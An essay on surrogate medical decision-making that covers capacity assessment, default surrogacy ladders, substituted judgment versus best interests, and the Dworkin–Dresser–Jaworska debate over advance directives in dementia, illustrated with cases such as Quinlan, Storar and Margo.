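# Surrogate decision-making in medicine as a model for inferring informed wishes

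## Who decides when a patient cannot, and by what rules?

In surrogate decision-making, one person makes medical choices for another who cannot. The patient may be an infant, or may be unconscious, delirious, sedated or far into dementia. The surrogate is someone the patient named beforehand or someone the law assigns, usually a close relative. American law has recognized the practice at least since 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court let the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, act as her guardian and authorize the removal of her respirator. Courts, legislatures and bioethicists have since developed rules about who may decide and on what basis.

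Patients often cannot make their own treatment decisions. *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making Before Death* (Silveira, Kim and Langa, 2010) used proxies' answers to a national survey to study 3,746 Americans who had died between 2000 and 2006 at the age of 60 or over. Of these people, 42.5% had needed a treatment decision near the end of life, and 70.3% of that group, or about three in ten of everyone studied, lacked the capacity to make it. A proxy's memory is a rough substitute for a bedside assessment, but the hospital figures are high too. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) puts incapacity at close to 40% of adult medical inpatients and above 90% of adults in some intensive care units. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a hospital study in which 47.4% of patients aged 65 and over needed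 a surrogate's involvement 48 hours after admission. "Involvement" is a looser test than incapacity, so this last figure may well include patients who still had a say.

### Capacity

A surrogate's authority normally begins when the patient lacks decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. The US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine and Biomedical and Behavioral Research gave an influential account of capacity in its 1983 report *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*. It requires that the patient be able to understand the relevant information, communicate with the people giving care, and reason about the alternatives in light of reasonably stable values and goals.

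Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient can have it for one choice and lack it for another at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of someone who can no longer manage a complex medical decision but may still decide well about everyday matters. Capacity can also return, so the Commission told assessors to look for the cause of the impairment and remove it where they could, rather than only judge whether the patient had capacity.

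*What Counts as a Surrogate Decision?* explains that doctors generally presume an adult has capacity until the person's behavior or medical condition raises a concern. Neither a diagnosis nor an eccentric choice is enough to establish incapacity. The Commission sees incapacity as a judgment that an informed layperson could make, using clinical tests as evidence, rather than as a medical category. A mental status examination, for instance, covers the patient's mood, memory, any delusions, grasp of abstract ideas, and awareness of where she is and what is happening. The assessor can err by taking a decision away from someone fit to make it, or by failing to protect someone from the harm of a choice she was never able to make properly.

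Such examinations can go badly wrong. Earle Spring was a 79-year-old dialysis patient in Massachusetts whose son asked a court for permission to stop the treatment. The neurologist Paul Hardy told the Commission that one psychiatrist had drawn conclusions about Spring's competence from the way he spoke, without recognizing that he had aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage.

In a harder case, from Tennessee in 1978, an elderly woman with gangrene refused to let surgeons amputate her feet. The judges described her as "intelligent, lucid, communicative and articulate" but ruled that she lacked capacity for this decision, because she wanted both to live and to keep her feet and would not discuss the evidence that she could not do both. They ordered the operation. If she had said that she would rather die than lose her feet, her case for refusing would have been much stronger,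 since courts have generally let competent patients forgo any treatment. It can be hard to tell these two kinds of refusal apart, and a doctor who dislikes a refusal has some motive to find fault with the patient's reasoning.

The Commission nevertheless wanted the attending physician to make the finding, with rules and review inside the hospital. It reserved the courts for cases where state law clearly required them or where a real dispute remained after that review. Court proceedings took time and money, and the Commission thought they often diffused responsibility without any closer scrutiny of the patient's interests. In an emergency there is no time for any of this, so doctors ordinarily treat the patient unless someone has already decided to forgo treatment.

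### Who becomes the surrogate

A patient can settle the question ahead of time with an advance directive, a document made with capacity that names a surrogate, states treatment wishes, or does both. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* gives the American names: a health care power of attorney names the surrogate, a living will states the wishes, and a combined directive does both. A court can also appoint a guardian for someone it has declared incompetent.

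Many patients have neither a chosen surrogate nor a guardian. DeMartino and colleagues report that only 20 to 29% of Americans have an advance directive, though the share is higher among those likely to need one. Silveira and colleagues found that 67.6% of people who had lost capacity when a decision was needed had a directive. When a patient has no chosen surrogate or guardian, the law may supply a default surrogate. DeMartino and colleagues reviewed the statutes in force in March 2016 in the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Forty-one of these 51 jurisdictions provided for a default surrogate, six more had rules only for special circumstances such as consent to research, and four had no provision. Thirty-five set a ranked list, or "surrogacy ladder", with spouse, children and parents near the top, though seven of those applied the ranking only to decisions about life-sustaining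 treatment. Twenty-three allowed a friend to serve, but ranked friends low. If people of equal rank disagreed, fourteen states followed the majority and seven required consensus. Thirty jurisdictions required the surrogate to be capable of making complex medical decisions, but none specified how a doctor should assess this in someone who is not their patient.

A ladder is quick to apply and spares the doctor from judging a family, but kinship can be a poor guide to closeness. A lawyer, David Spackman, described to the Commission a man who had lived for twenty years with a drinking buddy, and whose only relative was a daughter on the West Coast who had not seen him in those years. Most ladders would rank the daughter above the friend. The Commission also preferred families, chiefly because relatives tend to care most about the patient and know most about his or her values. But it defined "family"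 broadly enough to include friends, and it made the clinician responsible for picking the person who knew the patient best. It would exclude relatives who lacked capacity themselves, had abused or neglected the patient, had a substantial conflict of interest or intended to ignore the patient's stable values. West Virginia's statute comes close to this approach by letting the physician or nurse practitioner pass over a higher-ranking relative for someone better qualified. When DeMartino and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether the various ladders matched the people patients would pick.

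Custom also varies between countries. *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* found that 48.3% of 1,000 surrogates were the patient's eldest son and 4.9% were the spouse. Men made up 70.5% of the respondents, however, which may inflate the sons' share.

Some patients have no one to decide for them. A witness told the Commission that thousands of people, many of them in institutions, had no relative whom a court could appoint, and that "we have run out of volunteers". Some states had public guardianship agencies, but these lacked money and staff. A proposed guardianship service in Massachusetts would have cost $3,100 per patient per year at 1981 prices, and in one large city a non-emergency appointment could take eight months. The Commission wanted hospitals to be responsible for providing surrogates. Some states' priority lists of surrogates now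 end with a physician, a social worker or a hospital ethics committee. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* reports great variation in how far intensive care doctors turn to committees or courts before they limit treatment. The surrogate for such a patient is likely to be a stranger who knows little about what the patient valued, and that affects which standard the decision can follow.

### The order of standards

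The usual instruction to a surrogate has three steps:

1. Follow the patient's known wishes, above all those in an advance directive.
2. If there are none that settle the matter, choose what the patient would have chosen with capacity. This is substituted judgment.
3. If the evidence is too thin for that, choose what is best for the patient, all things considered. This is the best interests standard.

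Courts developed substituted judgment and best interests for family disputes and for the property of people who could not manage it, before either standard was used in medicine. A guardian could make a gift from an incompetent person's assets to a relative who had received such gifts before, as long as enough remained for the person's own support. By 1983 courts were applying both standards to treatment decisions, and the Commission thought some of their attempts at precision had only added to the confusion. Its report put substituted judgment first, with best interests as the fallback, and based the two standards on the values that govern care for competent patients, self-determination and welfare. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock then worked out the theory in *Deciding for Others* (1989), which became the standard reference. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision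 Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) summarizes substituted judgment as depending on the patient's known preferences and values and on the surrogate's confidence that they apply to the present condition and prognosis. Without that confidence, the surrogate moves to best interests, without presuming that staying alive is always what the patient needs.

The argument for putting a patient's wishes ahead of their welfare starts from how doctors treat competent patients, whose choices they respect even when they think them unwise. If doctors owe that deference to the person, then after the person loses capacity, the decision should still not be based on someone else's idea of a good outcome.

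Braun and colleagues illustrate the steps with two examples. Mr. H had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyzes the muscles. He had said many times over seven years that he never wanted to be on a ventilator, and he confirmed it as his breathing failed. When he became delirious, his wife only had to report his decision. Mrs. F had advanced lung disease and newly diagnosed metastatic cancer, and she had never discussed medical care with her husband. By the time she had spent ten days on a ventilator, she had also had a heart attack, a small stroke and kidney failure, and her husband had to choose between a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck, for longer ventilation) and comfort care. He asked the doctors to do everything while he came to terms with her dying. Of the two spouses, Braun and colleagues think only Mrs. F's husband was making a decision.

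For patients who have never had capacity, surrogates apply the best-interests standard directly, because there are no earlier competent choices from which to infer what the patient would choose now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against applying this standard too crudely. A child who cannot follow the details of two treatments may care intensely about dancing, and a surrogate who ignores that has not understood what is good for her.

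Surrogates using substituted judgment also face limits that patients do not. A competent adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, but the Commission would not let a surrogate refuse one based only on the patient's general dislike of transfusions. It wanted more direct confirmation of the patient's goals and values, because the evidence is uncertain and death is irreversible.

Writers differ on whether the first step, following the patient's prior directives, is separate from substituted judgment. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* lists it as a separate duty that comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a directive as an aid to substituted judgment, which makes it evidence, however strong, of what the patient would choose now. The difference matters when a directive fits the situation badly, because a surrogate can override it with better evidence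 of the patient's wishes only if the directive counts as evidence rather than a command.

The order is not universal. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, its principles underlie current legislation in many Western countries, but the United Kingdom combines the standards, while American practice ranks them. Australian law has moved toward the patient's own view. Its older statutes generally called for a mix of medical advice and best interests. According to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*, most current ones require the surrogate to make the decision they genuinely believe the patient would make, even if it fails a best interests test.

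### Stated wishes, informed wishes and interests

A surrogate who has learned the standards can still confuse a patient's past statements, her informed wishes, and her welfare. Her past statements are facts, such as what she wrote in a signed form or said after a funeral. Her informed wishes are what she would choose if she understood the relevant facts of her situation, and a surrogate has to infer them. What is good for her is a judgment about her welfare, and it can conflict with both, since people sometimes knowingly choose what is bad for them. Substituted judgment aims at something close to informed wishes, because a choice made with capacity involves understanding. But most of the evidence for it is what the patient said earlier, often before anyone knew which illness was coming.

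Smith, Lo and Sudore (2013), in *When Previously Expressed Wishes Conflict With Best Interests*, devised five questions for doctors and surrogates to use when a patient's earlier wishes conflict with her best interests. Widera, in *Is It Ever Appropriate to Ignore a Patient?*, introduces their framework with the case of an 85-year-old woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease who lives in a nursing home and likes to take her walker out into the garden. She falls and breaks her hip. Her advance directive asks for "Comfort Measures Only" and specifies no transfer to the hospital, but her physician believes that surgery would relieve her pain in the long term and might let her keep some mobility.

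Taken literally, the directive keeps her in the nursing home with pain medication. But its two instructions now conflict, because the operation may be the best comfort measure available and she can only have it in a hospital. Suppose her daughter remembers that her mother signed the form after watching a sister die slowly in intensive care, and that it was the machines she dreaded. The patient's informed wish might then be to have the operation and come home, with no ventilator and no resuscitation if something went wrong. Someone who looked only at her welfare might also want doctors to treat any complication, on a ventilator if necessary, provided she had a fair chance of getting back to the garden.

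The answers change again if she signed because she did not want to live on with Alzheimer's disease at all. In that case, a full explanation of the surgery might not change her refusal, but the pleasure she now takes in her walks would still count in favor of operating.

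## What does it mean to decide as the patient would have?

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) point out in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that substituted judgment combines a question with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have chosen with capacity, and the moral claim is that the surrogate ought to choose the same thing. Someone can accept either one and doubt the other. The question is odd because it is about a decision nobody ever makes.

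### The imagined choice

A counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if something false were true. To assess one, you change some of the facts, leave the rest alone and work out the consequences. In substituted judgment, the surrogate imagines that the patient has regained capacity and knows her condition, prognosis and options. The surrogate leaves her values, character and commitments to other people, a religion or a way of living as they were, because these would make the choice hers.

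The surrogate also has to imagine the patient as still having her illness. A stroke patient imagined in good health would not want stroke medication because she would not need it, and that is no reason to withhold it from the actual patient. In the Quinlan case, Chief Justice Hughes avoided this problem by supposing that Karen was "miraculously lucid for an interval", knew that her condition was irreversible, and would soon return to it.

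The philosopher Edward Wierenga argued in 1983 that even this version fails. Nagasawa's *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* explains Wierenga's argument through the case of Joseph Fox. Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order, fell into a coma during a hernia operation in 1979 and remained on a respirator with no chance of recovery. He had earlier discussed the Quinlan case with his community and agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors could withdraw a respirator only from a patient who was deeply unconscious and beyond hope. But if Fox were lucid, he would not be deeply unconscious, so he might beg the doctors to leave the respirator on in case the lucidity lasted.

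Nagasawa answers that the imagined Fox is choosing for the actual one. The surrogate looks for the possible world (a complete way that things might have been) most like ours in which Fox can give consent. She then considers whether Fox, in that world, would consent to ending the treatment in ours. People do something similar when they write a directive about their care in case they become unconscious. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this approach may avoid the logical problem, but they think its supporters have not understood the moral idea behind substituted judgment well enough.

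### What stays the same

A harder problem remains once the logic is in order. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard, as people usually state it, is too incomplete to guide anyone. Capacity comes in degrees, and a person's beliefs, moods and priorities change over a lifetime, so the surrogate needs to know which version of the patient to imagine. She could imagine the patient:

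- as she was when she last had capacity, which captures her latest views but perhaps also the effects of fear or early dementia on her judgment;
- as she was at the height of her powers, when she reasoned best, though perhaps decades ago and in a different life;
- as she characteristically made decisions, bad habits included;
- as she would be under ideal conditions, well informed, unhurried and free of pressure from others, although she may never have decided anything in that state.

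The surrogate's answer can depend on which version of the patient they imagine. Broström and colleagues describe a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life. If the surrogate imagines him in his characteristic state, he might well make no decision. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* has a similar case. Phil, a retired philosopher, lived for intellectual inquiry and his family, but late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks and began to avoid even minor decisions. A severe stroke then left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted his daughter to turn it off, but the older Phil would probably have found that decision too frightening, so the respirator would stay on.

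Broström's doctoral thesis, *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), favors some idealization. The surrogate should imagine the patient knowing the relevant facts, having thought the matter through and not being unduly influenced by anyone. This is close to asking about the patient's informed wishes, but it also makes the imagined patient less like the person the surrogate knew. How much to idealize depends on why the patient's answer is wanted.

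The surrogate also has to decide whether to consider how the patient would feel about someone else making the decision. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, note that a patient might have turned off her own ventilator, yet prefer to stay on it if her daughter had to decide and would feel lasting guilt for ending treatment. The daughter would miss this preference if she imagined her mother making the choice herself.

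Some cases still have a definite answer despite this objection. Mr. H consistently refused a ventilator for seven years, so he would give the same answer whichever version of him his wife imagines. The objection is strongest when a patient wavered, changed, or never faced a similar decision.

### A stroke, an old remark and a feeding tube

Suppose a 76-year-old retired bookkeeper has a severe stroke. Ten days later she is awake for parts of the day, but she cannot speak, follow a question or swallow safely, and she receives liquid food through a tube in her nose. Her doctors ask her son whether to place a longer-term tube through the wall of her abdomen. They expect her to need help with most things from now on, and they cannot yet say how much speech or swallowing will come back. She left no advance directive, but twelve years ago, as they drove home from visiting a neighbor on a ventilator,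 she told her son, "Don't ever let them keep me going on machines."

Her son has to make several inferences to get from her remark to a refusal of the tube, though his first thought is that she has already answered the question.

1. She said it and meant it as guidance. He may have misremembered the words, or tidied them up over twelve years. She may also have been voicing her distress about the neighbor, with no thought of instructing anyone.

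2. "Machines" included feeding tubes. She had just seen a ventilator. Brother Fox's remark was also about respirators, and people do treat the two differently. Karen Quinlan came off her respirator but lived for almost ten more years, still receiving food through a tube.

3. Her reason applies to her present condition. If she dreaded being unconscious with no hope of recovery, then her remark does not cover a woman who is awake and might improve. If she dreaded depending on others to wash and dress her, it covers this stroke rather well, and the tube hardly matters except that it keeps her alive in that state.

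4. She still held the view when she last had capacity. Perhaps she later nursed her husband through a long disability and came to think that such a life could be good. Phillips and Wendler hold that a surrogate should disregard values the patient is known to have abandoned while she still had capacity.

5. She would have let this reason decide the matter. She also cared about living to see a granddaughter's wedding, say, and perhaps she usually did what doctors recommended. Knowing each of these things about her does not settle how she would have weighed them.

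Small doubts add up. If the five inferences were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 33% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. Even if an inference is wrong, she might still have refused the tube for a reason her son has not thought of. He can improve his odds by asking his aunt what she remembers or by recalling how his mother behaved during earlier illnesses.

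The size of the gap also depends on what he wants to conclude. Her remark gives some support to removing the tube after several months if she is no better, but much less to refusing one now, while nobody knows how far she will recover.

### Is it still the patient's choice?

The usual defense of substituted judgment is that it extends the patient's autonomy, her right to make her own decisions, into a period when she cannot exercise it. The philosopher John Hardwig called autonomy "the main reason we embrace substituted judgment", and Jos Welie wrote that the patient keeps "some degree of authorship". To illustrate the intuition behind this, Phillips and Wendler describe a woman with Alzheimer's disease who declines until one day she falls just below the threshold for capacity. The day before, her doctors had to respect her decision even if her whole family objected, so it would be strange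 if her values stopped counting overnight.

Against this, Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, ask which reasons for letting people make their own choices still apply when the choice is imaginary. Making one's own decisions can feel good, but an unconscious patient feels nothing, and a confused one is more likely to care about what she wants at that moment. Choosing helps children learn to govern their own lives, but following an imagined choice will not restore capacity to someone with advanced dementia. Broström's thesis adds that people are the best judges of their own interests, that free choice and being accountable for it are valuable, and that people owe one another respect as individuals who can make claims. He and Johansson find that each reason either no longer applies when nobody has actually chosen, or needs a separate argument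 before it can support the standard. They do not present this as conclusive, but they think the burden of proof now lies with those who appeal to autonomy.

They seem right on the narrow point that a surrogate's prediction, however accurate, is not the patient's act, just as a perfect forecast of how someone would vote is not a ballot. The philosopher Daniel Brudney said of such patients that "the will is not in the picture."

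Phillips and Wendler accept this but think it leaves something out. They separate liberty, which others respect by not interfering with a person's decisions, from the broader good of having one's life follow one's own plans and values. If a man arrives at the hospital unconscious after a car crash, with no advance directive, the staff could avoid interfering by leaving him on a gurney in the hallway. But nobody would think they had respected his liberty, because he has made no decision for them to respect. They can still treat him in line with what he cared about. If this second kind of respect is what matters, the surrogate mainly needs to know the patient's values, and imagining his choice is only one way to work out what those values imply for treatment.

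### When there is little or nothing to go on

Courts have sometimes tried to imagine the choice of someone who never had the capacity to make medical decisions. John Storar, a 52-year-old New York man with a mental age of about eighteen months, had terminal bladder cancer and needed frequent blood transfusions. His doctors expected him to live three to six months. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked a court to stop the transfusions. The trial judge agreed, finding clear and convincing evidence that Storar would have wanted them stopped if he had been able to decide.

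Nagasawa thinks that no such evidence could exist. To find out what Storar would have wanted with capacity, we would have to know what sort of person he would have been, and we cannot learn that from anything in his life. Two possible worlds might be equally similar to ours, though he consents to stopping the transfusions in one and not in the other. An expert witness compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It also doesn't help to say that any reasonable person would have stopped the transfusions. The case was controversial because reasonable people disagreed, and there is no reason to suppose that Storar would have been an average person.

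In 1977, Massachusetts's highest court had nevertheless used substituted judgment for Joseph Saikewicz, who had also never had capacity. The same difficulty arises with babies and small children. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that even if someone could predict what a child will value as an adult, that prediction could not be a basis for substituted judgment in the adult sense, though it might help in working out the child's best interests. This objection limits the standard's scope, but the standard can still be used for the bookkeeper, who had 76 years to show what mattered to her.

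Other critics doubt that surrogates can decide as the patient would have, even for patients like her. In 2008 the physicians Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos argued that substituted judgment rests on a false empirical premise. Phillips and Wendler quote them as saying it "amounts to complicated guesswork". If substituted judgment is meant to give patients what they would have chosen, and surrogates often predict wrongly (in a third or more of end-of-life cases, according to a review that Wilkinson and colleagues cite), then autonomy is a much weaker reason to use it in practice.

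Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, reply that such findings give no reason to abandon the standard. Broström's thesis gives part of the reasoning. In the usual experiment, a patient says what she would want in some future illness and her relative tries to guess her answer. But her questionnaire answer may differ from what she would decide after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, and her relative might conceivably be better at predicting the considered decision. Broström also distinguishes using a standard to judge decisions from using it to instruct the people making them. Surrogates might do badly when told to predict the patient's choice and come closer to it by some other method. Even asking what they would want for themselves could work tolerably well.

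This reply protects substituted judgment as an ideal. But if a mismatch between the patient's stated choice and the surrogate's prediction cannot count as a failure, then a match cannot count as a success, and the bookkeeper's son has no way to find out whether his predictions are any good. Until someone shows that surrogates predict considered decisions better than stated ones, the critics have good reason to doubt the standard as a practical instruction.

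### Proposed replacements

In 2010 Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed replacing the three-step order of standards with a single judgment called "substituted interests". The surrogate decides what is best for the patient as a particular individual, taking account of her "authentic values, wishes, and real interests". The bookkeeper's son would describe what his mother was like instead of having to state what she would have said about the tube. Her love of independence or of her granddaughter would help determine what was good for her.

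This removes the fiction and perhaps some of the guilt. It also weakens protection for choices that other people think are bad for the patient. As Phillips and Wendler read the model, a surrogate for a Jehovah's Witness could weigh his refusal of blood against the years a transfusion would give him, and so might consent to the transfusion for a young man but not an old one. Sulmasy and Snyder have objected that this misrepresents them and that the two proposals barely differ. According to *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, a trade report, they wrote that whether their model served patients' values better and spared surrogates unnecessary burdens "will need to be studied".

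Phillips and Wendler propose instead that the surrogate choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. They keep the question of what she would have chosen as a rule of thumb, since people mostly choose in line with their values, but drop it where she would have chosen badly by her own standards. For example, a woman who always refused injections might now need intravenous antibiotics. If she refused because her religion forbade piercing the body, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused because of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, refusing on her behalf does not respect her. Likewise, the surrogate of a patient who habitually misjudged probabilities need not repeat that error.

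On this approach, several options may fit a patient's values equally well, so the surrogate need not search for a single right answer. The interests of the patient's family also count, to the extent that the patient cared about them. But the surrogate has to know which preferences the patient endorsed, and that is often harder to learn than the preferences themselves. A relative who dislikes the patient's likely choice could too easily attribute it to a fear the patient would have wanted to overcome. Wendler (2015), in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, reports that one commentator considers the original standard workable if people interpret it properly, and that another thinks the new approach does not differ significantly from it.

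Knowing what the patient valued may not settle how to act when those values conflict. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* proposes that the surrogate consider what she would decide if she held the patient's values. Phil's daughter would take on his love of inquiry and of his family, then reason as she normally does, without his late anxiety, and she would stop the respirator. The paper calls the result at best a "jointly autonomous" decision. This approach also makes it easier to choose which version of the patient to follow, because there is an obvious reason to prefer a person's most recent values even if her most recent state of mind was poor for making decisions. Its weakness is that two children who agree completely about what their mother valued could still decide differently because one is more cautious.

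In narrative approaches, the surrogate considers the patient's life as a whole. Jeffrey Blustein and Mark Kuczewski defended what the literature calls the "continuer view", on which a person's identity depends on the story she tells about her life and the surrogate's job is to complete that story in a way that fits. In Brudney's version, which appeals to authenticity, the surrogate tries to continue the life the patient actually led. A surrogate can do this without relying on any remark about machines, by drawing on how the bookkeeper spent her retirement or coped with widowhood. But many lives could fittingly end in more than one way. A proudly self-reliant woman might refuse the tube, or might work stubbornly at her swallowing exercises until she could do without it.

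A decision that is true to a patient's life can also repeat the patient's faults. Phillips and Wendler imagine a man who loved his family but who, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry with them, ignored their interests and always apologized afterwards. An authentic decision for him would seem to ignore their interests again. Brudney can reply that he never meant authenticity to be the only consideration. He gives it less weight than a patient's actual choice, and he would let the patient's best interests, or sometimes the family's, outweigh it. This makes his view more humane in such cases, but less useful to a patient whose relatives want something she would have hated.

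Broström leaves the instruction to surrogates unchanged but proposes a different justification for it. He suggests that people ask what a patient would have wanted because they respect her, and that a close relative may be psychologically unable to stop treating her as someone with a point of view. On this view, the surrogate must sincerely try to get the answer right, but an honest mistake does not in itself wrong the patient. This eases the burden on the bookkeeper's son somewhat, but it would be less welcome to his mother, who made her remark in the car because she cared what would happen to her.

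## Do earlier wishes still count when illness changes the person?

After her stroke, the bookkeeper could not tell her son anything, so he had only her past to go on. People with dementia can often still show what they enjoy and want, which may conflict with what they asked for years before. Under the usual order of standards, a surrogate should follow the earlier wishes. Several philosophers and lawyers doubt that a surrogate should do so when the patient's present life seems good.

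Their debate centers on Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in an apparently random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. *Losing persons*, a paper on pastoral care in dementia, quotes Firlik's remark that she was "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". The philosopher Ronald Dworkin later built a thought experiment around her. Suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. If she now had an illness that antibiotics would probably cure, such as pneumonia, should her doctors follow the directive and let her die?

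### Dworkin's case for the earlier refusal

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Dworkin asks why we should respect a choice that looks unwise. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know best what is good for them. He rejects it because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking when they would rather quit. He prefers the integrity view, on which the right to choose lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia has lost this general ability, so autonomy no longer gives her a right to have her present choices respected. But the right does protect the decision she made, while competent, about the shape of her whole life, including its end. Dworkin calls the right to have such a decision followed later "precedent autonomy".

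Dworkin argues that autonomy can protect a person's earlier decision even against what he wants now. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man is competent when he begs for blood, doctors should give it to him. This could be because an earlier decision is only evidence of what someone wants now, or because his plea is a new decision that replaces the old one. To find out which, Dworkin supposes that an accident has deranged the man, and that he will be appalled if he recovers and learns that he had a transfusion. He still wants the blood, but Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy. If that is right, wanting something is not enough to cancel an earlier decision. The person must also be able to make a new one, and Margo's dementia has left her unable to do so.

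The example is probably persuasive partly because the man recovers and would have to live with something he abhors. Dworkin replies that the man's later regret only confirms that he never changed his mind while competent. After all, doctors should give blood to a competent man who begs for it, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. That is a fair reply, but Margo will never recover, so she won't later feel wronged if her doctors treat her.

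Precedent autonomy applies to fewer people than substituted judgment does. It requires the patient to have actually made a decision with her present circumstances in mind, and a good guess about what she would have decided does not count. Dworkin thinks such guesses can only help show what is in her best interests. The bookkeeper's remark about machines would probably fail his test, as would anything most people with dementia said or wrote before they became ill.

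In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added an argument about what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which are interests in having the things one values come about. *Eudaimonia and well-being* gives the warmth of a heater on a cold day as an example of the first, and the plans that shape a person's life as a whole as an example of the second. A critical interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Similarly, Margo still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading, though she has forgotten that she thought so. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* gives the last step of the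 argument, which is that critical interests matter more than experiential ones to how well a life goes overall, so following the directive is also best for her.

This argument can also favor prolonging the life of someone with dementia. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out that someone could value the quality of her experiences and want her whole life to reflect that. If Margo had been such a person, her critical interests would favor giving her the antibiotics.

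Dworkin concluded that if a patient with dementia pleads for treatment she earlier refused, respecting her autonomy requires doctors to deny it. He admitted that this conclusion was austere. He allowed that doctors might be unable to bring themselves to deny the treatment, or might have other good reasons to provide it, but he insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy.

### Dresser's defense of the present patient

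The law professor Rebecca Dresser thinks Dworkin gives the earlier Margo too much power. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. She had argued in 1986 that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future. If the earlier Margo's hopes for her life went unfulfilled, that is sad, but letting her die of pneumonia cannot change it.

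Dresser thinks surrogates should examine the patient's current interests. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, she doubts that dignity and privacy, which matter to most competent adults, still affect the well-being of many people with severely impaired mental abilities. Following a refusal based on these concerns could therefore seriously harm the patient. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities support limits on what a directive can control.

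Dworkin's example of the sailor's boat partly answers this by showing that people can sometimes serve an interest from the past. But preserving the boat doesn't harm its dead owner, whereas following the directive would deprive Margo of every pleasure she has left. The example establishes that her earlier interest still counts for something, but Dworkin needs to show that it outweighs her present interests.

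### Is she still the same person?

Dresser also raised a more radical doubt, about whether the patient is still the same person. On one influential theory, a person continues to exist only as long as enough psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, link the earlier and later stages of their life. Severe dementia might break so many of these connections that the woman who signed the directive no longer exists. Her directive would then be an attempt to control somebody else's medical care. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he acknowledged that if he was wrong, he would have to abandon many of his arguments.

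Even so, a theory of identity may not settle whether earlier wishes still count. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock considered the case in which the earlier person no longer exists and her successor lacks the capacities needed to be a person in the moral sense. They argued that the earlier person keeps "something like a property right" over this successor, presumably much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this needs further defense, because Margo, unlike a corpse, is conscious.

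Jeff McMahan reached a similar verdict without claiming that the patient has become someone else. He argues that people's special concern for their own future should weaken as their psychological connections to it weaken. The earlier and later Margo would then have little reason to care about each other's interests, almost as if they were two individuals. He still sides with the earlier Margo, because her interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life and because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in staying alive. The second reason is hard to accept when the patient is as happy as Margo.

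### Jaworska on the capacity to value

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but thinks he misdescribes many of the patients. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she disputes his premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

Jaworska's argument depends on separating two abilities that Dworkin treats as one, holding values and working out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease may damage the second long before it destroys the first. A woman in the middle stages might be constantly confused by her failing short-term memory and unable to arrange a visit from her daughter, yet still care deeply about her family. Earlier in life, she may have valued independence above everything and refused life-prolonging treatment for that reason. She has since lost that commitment, but her attachment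 to her family gives her a strong interest in living. Jaworska holds that this interest should guide her care, and that the surrogate should help her act on the values she still has.

This seems the best reply to Dworkin for patients in the middle stages. He deferred to people because they have convictions to live by, and it would be odd to ignore the convictions such a woman still has just because she can't plan her week. It is less clear what the argument implies for Margo. She enjoys painting, but we can't tell from Firlik's description whether it matters to her the way a family does or is only a pleasant way to pass the afternoon. Seana Shiffrin requires less of the patient than Jaworska does. She sees controlling one's experience through one's own choices as a central part of autonomy, so on her view a patient who can still choose and show preferences has a claim to have them respected.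 A defender of Dworkin can answer that values deserve a different kind of respect from preferences.

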